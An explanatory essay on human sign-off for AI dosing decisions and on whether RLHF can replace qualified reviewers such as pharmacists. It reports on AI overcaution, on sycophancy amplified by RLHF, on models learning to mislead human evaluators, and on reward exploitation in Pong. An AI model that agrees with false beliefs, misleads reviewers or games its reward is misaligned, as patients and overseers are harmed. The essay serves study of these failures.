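# Human checkpoints for critical AI decisions, and whether RLHF can replace qualified reviewers

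## Where a professional can check an AI system

A human checkpoint is a point where an AI system's proposed action cannot proceed until a person decides on it. For example, a doctor may have to sign off an AI-written prescription before the pharmacy receives it. Professionals can also influence an AI system much earlier, while its developer is still building it. The best-known way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind of output they are likely to prefer.

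The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to reviewing live decisions or to rating answers during training. IBM's guide to the term lists data labelling and RLHF alongside the power to pause or override a live decision. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* distinguishes between directing an AI assistant, taking over from an agent at key moments, checking finished output and scoring answers during training. So a company that promises a human in the loop may mean that a physician will read the patient's chart, or only that somebody rated answers to similar questions a year earlier.

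### A dose of blood thinner

A hypothetical 78-year-old man is in hospital with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. He takes 20 mg of the blood thinner rivaroxaban once a day. His kidneys, which remove part of the drug, are failing. An AI system reads his chart and proposes cutting the dose to 15 mg.

This example uses an invented patient but a real dosing problem. Rivaroxaban doses depend on creatinine clearance, the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine, a waste product, each minute. *Appropriateness of rivaroxaban and apixaban dosing in hospitalized patients*, a study that judged prescriptions against US guidance, treated 20 mg a day as the correct dose for a clearance above 50 mL per minute. Below that level, the dose is reduced. Doctors usually estimate clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault equation, which for a man is (140 − age)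 × weight in kg ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL). At 70 kg and a creatinine of 0.9, this patient's clearance is 67. At a creatinine of 1.5, it is 40, so the dose drops to 15 mg.

A correctly calculated dose may still be wrong, because the equation assumes that creatinine is steady. If creatinine was 0.9 yesterday and 1.5 today, it is probably still rising, the kidneys are doing worse than the estimate suggests, and the right step may be to stop the drug and repeat the test. A pharmacist can see this by comparing the two lab results, but may miss it by reading only the AI's proposal, since the arithmetic there is correct.

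Too much of the drug causes bleeding and too little leaves the patient open to a stroke, so *Acute Stroke and Atrial Fibrillation* gives overdosing and underdosing equal weight. People also make these mistakes without AI. In *Drug-related problems associated with direct oral anticoagulants*, a review of records at a large teaching hospital, pharmacists found problems in 9.8% of patients on rivaroxaban and similar drugs. Dosing problems were the most common, and patients with poor kidney function were more likely to have a problem.

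Language models also make mistakes on similar dosing tasks. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots three cases of acute kidney injury between July and September 2025 and asked for antibiotic doses. Agreement with the doses the researchers had drawn from the literature averaged 63%, ranging from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians. When one investigator repeated a prompt, the daily dose could change by as much as 1000% of the lowest answer. In one reply, Claude handled the clearance equations correctly but recommended a dose well below the consensus and made a unit error. These were mostly free versions, now more than a year old, and antibiotics are not blood thinners, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a system bought by a hospital in late 2026 would perform. The type of mistake is more relevant here, because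 a reviewer who sees correct-looking equations can miss a wrong dose unless they redo the calculation.

A critical decision is one where an error causes serious harm or is hard to reverse, and the rivaroxaban dose meets both conditions. A qualified reviewer is a person with the training, and where the law requires it the licence, to make the decision unaided. Here that could be a hospital pharmacist or a physician, but not a clerk with an "approve" button. An embedded professional is a practitioner with a standing role in a model's training, testing or use, rather than one whom a developer pays per label. The same pharmacist might fill both roles, working with the developer on Mondays and reviewing doses on the ward the rest of the week.

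### Before release

Suppose the developer of the dosing system brings that pharmacist in early. She can write the reply she would want to see for a chart like the one above, including the warning that creatinine is still rising, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. She can also compare outputs, which RLHF depends on. The model produces two replies to one chart, and she picks the better one. The developer then uses many such choices to train a second model to predict which replies people like her will prefer.

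She can also write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading answers. It might add points for checking whether creatinine is stable and subtract points for giving a dose without mentioning kidney function. The developer can use the rubric to grade far more answers than she could read. She can also test the model before release on charts that lack a weight, mix up units or leave out a drug, and report the model's errors.

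Professionals are doing some of this checking in Utah, where since January 2026 the state has let a company called Doctronic use an AI system to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that an outside red team (testers who attack a system to find its weak points) identified potential vulnerabilities to hostile use. The office judged that the pilot's guardrails left little chance of harm to typical users. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* credits independent pharmacists with reviewing the list of drugs the system can renew, which includes the blood thinner rivaroxaban but leaves out controlled substances and injectables.

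This kind of work can improve the proposals for every patient with failing kidneys, most of whom the pharmacist will never meet. But she does all of it before the 78-year-old man comes into hospital, so she doesn't have his lab results.

### In use

On the ward, the pharmacist can approve each proposal before it takes effect, which is the only arrangement that counts as a checkpoint in the strict sense. The 15 mg stays a proposal until she accepts, changes or refuses it, and the change waits if she is busy.

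The professional can also let the system change doses by itself while she monitors the changes on her screen. She can halt a change before a nurse gives the tablet, but a dose now goes through unless she acts. A third option is to audit a sample of decisions afterwards. This comes too late for the current patient, but it can expose a fault that would otherwise hurt the next one.

Utah's pilots begin by requiring physician approval, then reduce the review in stages. Under Doctronic's contract, as Healthesystems summarises it, a physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy. Physicians then review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, and after that review becomes monthly. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a 10% sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's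 letter to the state's worried medical board, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), makes the move to the second phase conditional on consistent safety in the first. A second company, Nolla Health, has an AI system that writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, review those for the next 400 weekly afterwards, and then spot-check at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

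If a physician reviews a random 10% of prescriptions, a single wrong one has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. A repeated fault is easier to find. If it affects 20 prescriptions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But the physician must still recognise the fault, and by then 20 patients have had the wrong treatment. That may be acceptable for an acne cream whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but much less so for a blood thinner.

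Professionals' reviews of an AI system in use can also help train it. In the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, the AI system referred 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests as a result. A physician's judgment about one patient can therefore make the system less cautious with later patients, even if she didn't intend that.

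### When the reviewer goes along with the machine

A professional in any of these positions is useful only if she notices the system's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without adequate checking, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when the pharmacist approves 15 mg of rivaroxaban for a patient who should stop taking it. In an error of omission, she misses something because the system failed to flag it. For example, the patient may have started an antifungal drug on Tuesday that raises rivaroxaban levels in the blood, but the system proposes a dose without mentioning the antifungal, and the pharmacist doesn't look for it. Errors of omission are harder to guard against at an approval screen, which shows only what the system has put there.

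*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that produced both kinds of error. In it, 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed for nine fictional patients, each of whom had one drug on their list that was clearly unsafe for them. The software gave correct alerts for some patients and no alerts for others. For the rest, it missed the unsafe drug and warned against a safe one.

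| Software support | Scenarios in which students missed the dangerous drug | Scenarios in which students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49% | 7% |
| Correct alerts | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong alerts | 78% | 64% |

The students did this even though the researchers had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them always to check them against the software's built-in drug reference. The figures may not apply directly to hospital wards, because the participants were students, few had any training in electronic prescribing, and the alerts were simple warnings rather than the fluent explanations a language model can attach to a dose. Missing alerts and false alerts also always occurred together, so distraction may explain some of the missed drugs. But the top two rows matter as much as the last one, because they show that students working alone missed the dangerous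 drug about half the time and that good software removed most of those errors. A hospital that switched the software off to avoid automation bias would therefore have made its patients less safe.

AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, which is the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially when it is highly reliable. A pharmacist checking an AI system that rarely errs gets little practice at finding errors and has little reason to expect one, so improving the system can make the pharmacist worse at reviewing it.

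This is also why agreement rates are hard to interpret. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians in the Doctronic pilot agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI system recommended. A figure like that could come from a good system with careful reviewers or a mediocre system with reviewers who approve without reading. In the other 9% of cases, physicians wanted more information, such as lab results, so at least some of them were reading. The agreement rate doesn't measure how many bad renewals they approved.

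### Why the question is pressing in 2026

For most of the history of medical software, reviewers clearly knew more than was built into the software. That is no longer a safe assumption, because models now score higher than physicians on some written tests. If a model is right more often than the pharmacist who reviews its output, each of her overrides could as easily introduce an error as remove one.

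AI systems have also begun to take actions themselves. Axios reported that Operator, an early OpenAI agent, handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. Nolla's system, in use since October 5, 2026, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. American medicine has relied for more than a century on laws that let only licensed professionals prescribe, and Utah has waived its own for these pilots. The invented case goes further than Doctronic's pilot allows, because Doctronic's system cannot change a treatment plan. Utah's medical board doubts that the difference is large. In its letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, it argued that even renewing a prescription takes clinical judgment, including the judgment to adjust a dose safely.

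Whether a professional can check an AI system also depends on time. AHRQ describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer. Oskowitz, in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), looks forward to doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today. Such a doctor would have much less time for each patient, and reviewing AI decisions would save her little time if she had to work out every case again from the chart before approving it.

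Which work developers and hospitals should ask professionals such as the pharmacist to do depends on two questions. The first is how much of her judgment RLHF can build into the model, so that nobody needs to supply it again at the bedside. The second is whether she catches the errors when she reviews a live proposal.

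## How RLHF turns raters' comparisons into a model's behaviour

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of RLHF on simulated robots and video games. A programmer would struggle to write a formula for a good backflip, but almost anybody can watch two attempts and pick the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train models. Contractors with no special expertise read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then compared pairs of clips lasting a second or two, taking three to five seconds over an average pair. The researchers judged the backflips themselves, and a simulated robot learned the move from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

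Judging a dose of rivaroxaban takes clinical training and more than five seconds. But developers of language models have kept the same basic method of learning from raters' comparisons.

### Collecting comparisons

The standard early example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test measured how well candidates spotted and handled sensitive content and how often their rankings of replies matched the researchers'. It didn't measure medical, legal or other professional knowledge.

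The contractors first wrote their own replies to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced a starting model. For each of about 33,000 more prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine of the model's replies from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, so the researchers got far more comparisons than they had prompts.

Raters in this group agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and raters in a separate group, whose answers were not used for training, agreed on 77.3%. Chance agreement would be 50%. Ouyang and colleagues considered the rates quite high, and researchers on an earlier text-summarisation project had agreed with one another 73% of the time. Much of the disagreement may be harmless, since nearly half the prompts asked for writing such as a story or an advert, and people have different tastes in such writing. Agreement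 is also a poor measure of accuracy, because raters who share a misconception about a drug will agree about it.

For cost reasons, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so the researchers usually couldn't tell whether a second would have chosen differently. The choice of raters can matter a lot. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge. That is a sensible rule, but when a contractor skips a dosing question, the model gets no feedback on it.

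The instructions given to raters also affect the model's behaviour. During training, OpenAI asked its contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, reversing that order only for the final evaluation. It also told them to reward humility about uncertain claims. The finished model sometimes hedged on questions with an obvious answer, such as what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the humility instruction was partly responsible.

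### Fitting the reward model

The reward model, which predicts the raters' choices, takes a prompt and a reply and produces a single number, the reward. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things from pairwise contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies, the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

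P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap d. With no gap, the probability that a rater picks A is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2.2 makes it 90%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this formula is an approximation of human preferences that often works well.

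Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. For each pair, the developer computes −log P(chosen reply beats rejected reply), which is small when the reward model predicted the choice and large when it confidently predicted the opposite. Training lowers the average of this value over all the pairs. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the preferences of raters in its training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the raters agreed with each other.

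The formula uses only the difference between two replies' rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would change nothing. A high reward therefore means that raters would probably prefer the reply to the alternatives, not that it is safe. If every reply to a dosing question is dangerous, one of them still gets the top score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. It also says that if the rejected replies are all obviously bad, the model may learn a preferred format but not subtle truthfulness. For example, if a pharmacist only compared good doses with absurd ones, the reward model would learn very little about wrong doses that could fool another pharmacist.

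### Training the model against the reward

In the last step, the model writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Nobody needs to read the replies, because the reward model scores them in place of the raters. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step, with no human labels.

A model that did nothing but chase reward would find the reward model's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The reward captured part of what the raters wanted, and the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. They found it better to keep collecting comparisons as the program changed. Developers of language models also add a penalty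 for moving away from the starting model, which gives the usual objective of RLHF:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply, π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of log(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)) over replies generated by π. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as π concentrates on replies that π_ref rarely gave. The larger the penalty weight β, the more training favours staying close to the starting model over increasing the reward.

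Raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should use only the information provided, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So ordinary raters' comparisons can improve accuracy as well as style, at least when raters can check the reply against a provided text.

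### Nine raters and one pharmacist

Suppose a developer asks ten people to compare two replies about the 78-year-old whose creatinine has risen from 0.9 to 1.5 since yesterday. Reply A is fluent, works through the clearance equation correctly and recommends 15 mg of rivaroxaban. Reply B is clumsier and advises withholding the drug and repeating the blood test. Nine people prefer A. The tenth, the pharmacist, prefers B because A's dose is unsafe while the patient's kidney function is still declining.

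If the reward model fits these ten votes exactly, it gives A a 90% chance of beating B. The odds are 9 to 1, so the reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the exact solution to the RLHF objective. The best possible model multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by e raised to the power of r ÷ β, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two replies, this gives:

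odds of A over B after training = starting odds × e^(reward gap ÷ β)

If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply and β is 0.5, the odds after training are e^(2 × ln 9) = 9², or 81 to 1 in favour of the unsafe dose. The model therefore recommends that dose about 98.8% of the time, although 10% of the raters, including the only one qualified to judge, voted against it.

Training can exaggerate the vote because the raters' odds fix the reward gap, but the penalty weight, β, determines how strongly that gap affects the model's choices. With β at 1, the trained model would match the raters and pick A at 9 to 1. With β at 0.25, the odds would be 6,561 to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows more generally that if an undesirable trait is more common among high-scoring replies, stronger optimisation spreads it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models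 with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raters who split 51 to 49, where a model that maximises reward with no penalty always gives the majority's answer. The paper calls the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse" and shows that it can occur even with the penalty and a reward model that represents the raters perfectly.

One reason is that the starting model's tendencies carry over into the trained model. In this example, if the starting model was already 4 times as likely to give the fluent reply as the pharmacist's, the trained model would be 324 times as likely to. The two replies would end up equally likely only if the starting model had been 81 times as likely to give the pharmacist's reply.

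A gentler penalty setting would not protect the patient, because a model that matched the raters exactly would still recommend the unsafe dose nine times out of ten for this chart. The more serious problem is that the data record the pharmacist's vote only as one person's preference for B, without her reason. She could have disliked A's tone, clicked the wrong button or known that A could make the patient bleed.

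Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. On that assumption, about 5% of votes go to the worse option even when the better one is obvious, and ten raters will produce at least one such vote about 40% of the time. A lone dissent therefore looks much like noise. Applying their correction to the nine-to-one vote raises the fitted gap from 2.2 to 2.8, because carelessness now accounts for part of the dissent and the pharmacist's vote counts for less.

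*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects reduce the votes on a pair to the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. In this example, the model would then learn only that A beat B, not by what margin.

A theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows more generally that the fitting combines raters' unrecorded reasons by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that divide people. That makes it a reasonable way to choose a tone of voice, but a bad way to choose a dose if most raters can't recognise a dangerous one.

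Averaging also removes mistakes. If nine pharmacists had preferred B and one tired colleague had preferred A, averaging would have suppressed the error. A real reward model also learns from tens of thousands of pairs rather than one. If the pharmacist compared hundreds of charts and consistently rejected doses that had not been adjusted for a rising creatinine, the reward model might learn the pattern and apply it to charts she never saw. Her influence then depends on how many of the relevant comparisons come from raters with the same knowledge.

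### What developers use now

By 2026, developers had several ways to replace parts of this process. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still calls RLHF the dominant way to train on human preferences, but describes direct preference optimisation as increasingly popular and feedback from AI models as a major new trend.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same comparisons but needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The developer trains the language model directly on each pair, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. The quantity to minimise for each pair is −log of the logistic function of:

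β × [log(π(chosen) ÷ π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) ÷ π_ref(rejected))]

Nine votes for A and one for B push this expression, with A as the chosen reply, towards ln 9. With equal starting odds and β at 0.5, the model's odds in favour of A are again 81 to 1. DPO is simpler and needs less compute, but it optimises the same objective with the same data, so in theory it treats the pharmacist's dissent the same way.

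With AI feedback, a language model compares the replies. In the best-known version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model judges them against principles written by people. Coyne cites early studies in which AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, at a much lower cost. This could help the pharmacist, because the judging model can apply the creatinine check in her rubric directly, whereas a reward model would have to infer it from her votes. But the judging model may also favour a reply for its fluency, particularly if no written principle covers the case.

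Verifiable rewards replace preferences when a program can check the answer, for instance by running code or comparing a number with a known solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists such task verifiers alongside ordinary raters, experts and AI feedback as sources of training labels. Verifiers suit mathematics and programming well, but a program that checked a dose against only the equation and the table of doses would give the 15 mg reply full marks. To catch the error, somebody would have to know that creatinine might still be rising and write a check for it.

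These accounts show which methods the field uses, but not how much each one contributes to a particular product. A hospital told that a system "uses RLHF" learns little about whether a pharmacist, a freelancer, another model or a program judged its dosing answers. It would do better to ask the vendor who or what judged them.

### What raters are for

Coyne argues that developers are often unclear about why a rater's judgment should count. He gives three possible reasons, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and they lead to different choices of rater.

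On the extension model, raters stand in for the developer's own staff, who lack the time to judge every reply, so the best rater is whoever would answer as the staff would. A developer can test candidates against its own answers, drop those who diverge and overrule the rest when it disagrees. Coyne classes InstructGPT as an example of this model. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers, and when hiring raters they applied a rough cutoff of 75% agreement with their own judgments. That approach is fine for deciding how chatty a model should be, but for questions about drug doses it could screen out a pharmacist because she knows more than the researchers do.

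On the evidence model, raters supply information that the developer lacks. If the question is factual, the developer should choose raters for their knowledge and can exclude those who lack it. Coyne's example is whether a medication dose is correct. If the question is what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a joke offensive, the developer needs a representative sample of that community, and the raters don't need qualifications.

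Condorcet's jury theorem supports Coyne's emphasis on knowledge. It shows that a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote if its members judge independently and each is right more often than not. Eleven raters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 75% of the time. If a fluent but wrong reply lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more such raters lowers that figure further.

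On the authority model, raters' judgments count because of whom the raters represent. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", which a developer should draw at random from the population and should not overrule just because the developer disagrees with it. This approach suits questions that have no agreed answer, such as how a model should handle a political controversy. In the rivaroxaban case, the closest equivalent may be how much extra bleeding risk is worth accepting to prevent a stroke. A pharmacist can estimate both risks, but patients have a claim to decide how to weigh them.

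Mixing the roles carelessly can make all of them fail. InstructGPT's contractors had to judge whether replies were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that they could not tell whether to apply OpenAI's standards, their community's or their own. Extension and evidence usually conflict, but they are compatible when the developer just wants raters to track the facts. Coyne recommends a separate training process for each quality. In the nine-to-one example, all ten people could rate clarity while only pharmacists rated the dose.

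That design seems right to me, but the developer still has to decide how to combine the two scores, and Coyne does not claim to settle that. Reply A can still get the higher combined score if enough clarity can make up for a bad dose.

### RLHF and the review of a case

Even if a developer hired only pharmacists as raters, their task would differ from their work on a ward, where they have the patient's chart and can refuse a dose. InstructGPT's contractors could not see the setting in which someone would use a reply. The researchers at first asked them to mark potentially harmful replies, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

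The models also differ in who is responsible. Coyne thinks the extension model leaves responsibility with the developer, while the other two shift some of it to raters because they give the developer grounds not to interfere with raters' judgments. He warns of developers who advertise independent experts but keep the power to overrule them, and so appear to have passed on responsibility they still hold. A pharmacist who approves a particular dose, by contrast, has made a decision about a patient under her own name.

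| | RLHF | Review of a live case |
|---|---|---|
| Object judged | Alternative replies to the same prompt | One proposed action for one patient |
| Timing | During training, before the model meets the patient | After the proposal and before it takes effect |
| Information available | The prompt and the replies, usually without the setting of use | The chart, recent results and answers from staff or the patient, if the reviewer has access and time |
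| Effect of a dissent | Shifts the training data slightly for all later cases, and other raters can outvote it | Blocks or changes this proposal, but leaves the model as it was unless the developer trains on the review |
| Power to stop the action | None | Yes, if the system must wait for approval |
| Accountability | Mainly the developer, which chooses the raters and decides how to use their votes | The reviewer for the approval, alongside the hospital and the developer for their own parts |

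## Can RLHF stand in for a qualified reviewer?

A hospital that wanted to do without the pharmacist's approval could argue that training has already put her judgment into the model. The argument needs five premises:

1. Raters can tell right outputs from wrong ones.
2. Their preferences follow correctness, rather than fluency or agreement with the user.
3. The reward model extends their judgments correctly to cases no rater saw.
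4. Training against the reward model does not exploit its mistakes.
5. A model with good habits can do what a reviewer does for a live case, which includes using facts about that patient and stopping an unsafe action.

The first four premises are about training, and better raters, data or algorithms might make them true. The fifth would need defending even if training worked perfectly. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) drew a related distinction between problems that researchers can solve within RLHF and limits that call for other methods. They counted people's poor judgment of difficult tasks among the limits, so fixing some of the training problems may require more than better RLHF.

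### Raters' judgment

Nine of the ten raters in the rivaroxaban example missed the unsafe dose. Raters also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who had scored the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, which collects ratings of chatbot replies, one person gave identical greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. When two prompts meant the same thing, a rater's scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

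These errors don't cancel out, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. A developer who averages everyone's scores therefore gets a more permissive standard of harm. The gap also helps explain why dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Screening out inconsistent raters in advance looks difficult, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

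None of this shows that the consistent raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. The figures for reworded prompts come from only three pairs, all about harm, a subject on which many people have no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to be more stable when one reply is clearly better than another.

Raters who are short of time can also misjudge questions with one right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, and could see the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. They were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten computing and electronics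 students, who had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it, were wrong 31% of the time. These error rates are for models that had not yet gone through RLHF.

A developer might ask raters to explain their votes, to separate the considered ones from the careless ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this would work. Wu asked 50 people online to choose between pairs of AI replies and explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant chose a reply that traced the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Explanations written after an unnoticed swap were no shorter than explanations of real choices and took no less time to write. The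 page showed only one reply, so participants had to spot the swap from memory, and their original choices may have been sound. Even so, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a rater thought about the vote.

One response is to give raters more time and better tools. Wen and colleagues list several tools, including AI-written critiques, debates between models, generated test cases and splitting a task into smaller parts. They add that most research on these tools had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind a pharmacist would need help with.

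Another option is to let models do the rating. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred a reply they had rejected, and nine almost never accepted this. But when he correctly named a model's choice and then pressed it to change that choice, the typical model gave way 91% of the time. Nobody normally argues with an automated grader, so the second result matters less for training than for a model that discusses a dose with an insistent doctor.

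### Correctness, confidence and agreement

Raters who notice a factual error may not care much about it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in 900 outputs, such as news summaries and how-to guides. A second group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals to answer lowered the scores most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

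In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either assertively or cautiously and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. To estimate the true error rate, the researchers checked 300 outputs for each error type themselves. Crowdworkers underestimated the number of factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Good answers may sound more assured, so the correlation doesn't show that tone drove the scores. The missed errors are stronger evidence, although they rely on the researchers' own judgment of what was false.

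Hosking and colleagues also found a problem for Coyne's proposal to rate each quality separately. When they showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different question, the crowdworkers rated it as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. If nine laypeople had to rate "safety of the dose" on its own line, they might just record their general impression of the reply again, so separate ratings need raters who can judge the quality in question.

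The models in these experiments are now obsolete, but the bias towards confidence persists. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models give higher scores to answers that express confidence, which encourages a language model to stop hedging even when it is uncertain.

Agreement can mislead raters in a similar way. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* added hints to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was false. For each question, the study generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. A junior doctor who types "I think 15 mg is right" gives a dosing system the same kind of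 hint.

These percentages also mean the reward favoured the correction on most prompts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports significant sycophancy in all five reward models it covers, but much less in the four recent ones than in the older one. Developers can evidently reduce the bias, though they haven't removed it.

### From rated cases to new ones

Even if raters' votes are sound, they cover only the charts the raters saw, and the reward model has to generalize from them to other patients' charts. Developers usually check this by measuring how often the model picks the reply that raters preferred in comparisons held out from training. Wu tested how informative that check is by randomly reversing some of the votes in a public set of comparisons and training two small reward models on the result.

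Reversing 10% of the votes lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few quality checks would catch. The gap in reward between better and worse replies shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the votes were wrong, and for the larger model, when about 33% were. Errors in close calls did the most damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of votes where the two replies were hardest to tell apart, the models lost nearly all they had learned, but they kept most of it when he reversed the 30% that were easiest.

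Close calls matter most in critical decisions, because an absurd dose is unlikely to fool anyone. A developer could therefore report respectable accuracy for a reward model that has learned little about the doses that might fool someone. Wu's models had at most 2 billion parameters, and the larger one tolerated twice as many bad votes as the smaller one, so his thresholds probably don't apply to the biggest systems of 2026. Testing the reward model on difficult charts for which pharmacists have agreed on the answer would be a more useful check.

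Reviewers fail on unfamiliar cases too. A pharmacist who has never treated a patient with a rare clotting disorder may reason from more common patients and get the dose wrong, much as a model might. Her advantage is that she can recognise the case as unusual and call a haematologist. A developer can train a model to express uncertainty in such cases, but only if raters reward it for doing so, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers gave their lowest quality scores to cautious answers. Rewarding uncertainty too often may also make a model hedge on easy questions, as InstructGPT did.

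### What optimisation does with the mistakes

Because training favours whatever scores well, it can also spread the reward model's mistakes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* contains an exact formula for the effect under the usual RLHF objective. If p is the starting model's probability of agreeing with a user's false belief, ideal training changes it by:

p × (1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) ÷ M_all

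Each M is the average of e^(reward ÷ β) over the agreeing replies, the correcting replies or all replies, where β is the penalty weight in the RLHF objective. Agreement rises whenever M_agree is larger than M_correct. If M_agree is three times as large, a model that agreed with the false belief 50% of the time before training will agree 75% of the time afterward, and a model that agreed 2% of the time will agree about 5.8% of the time.

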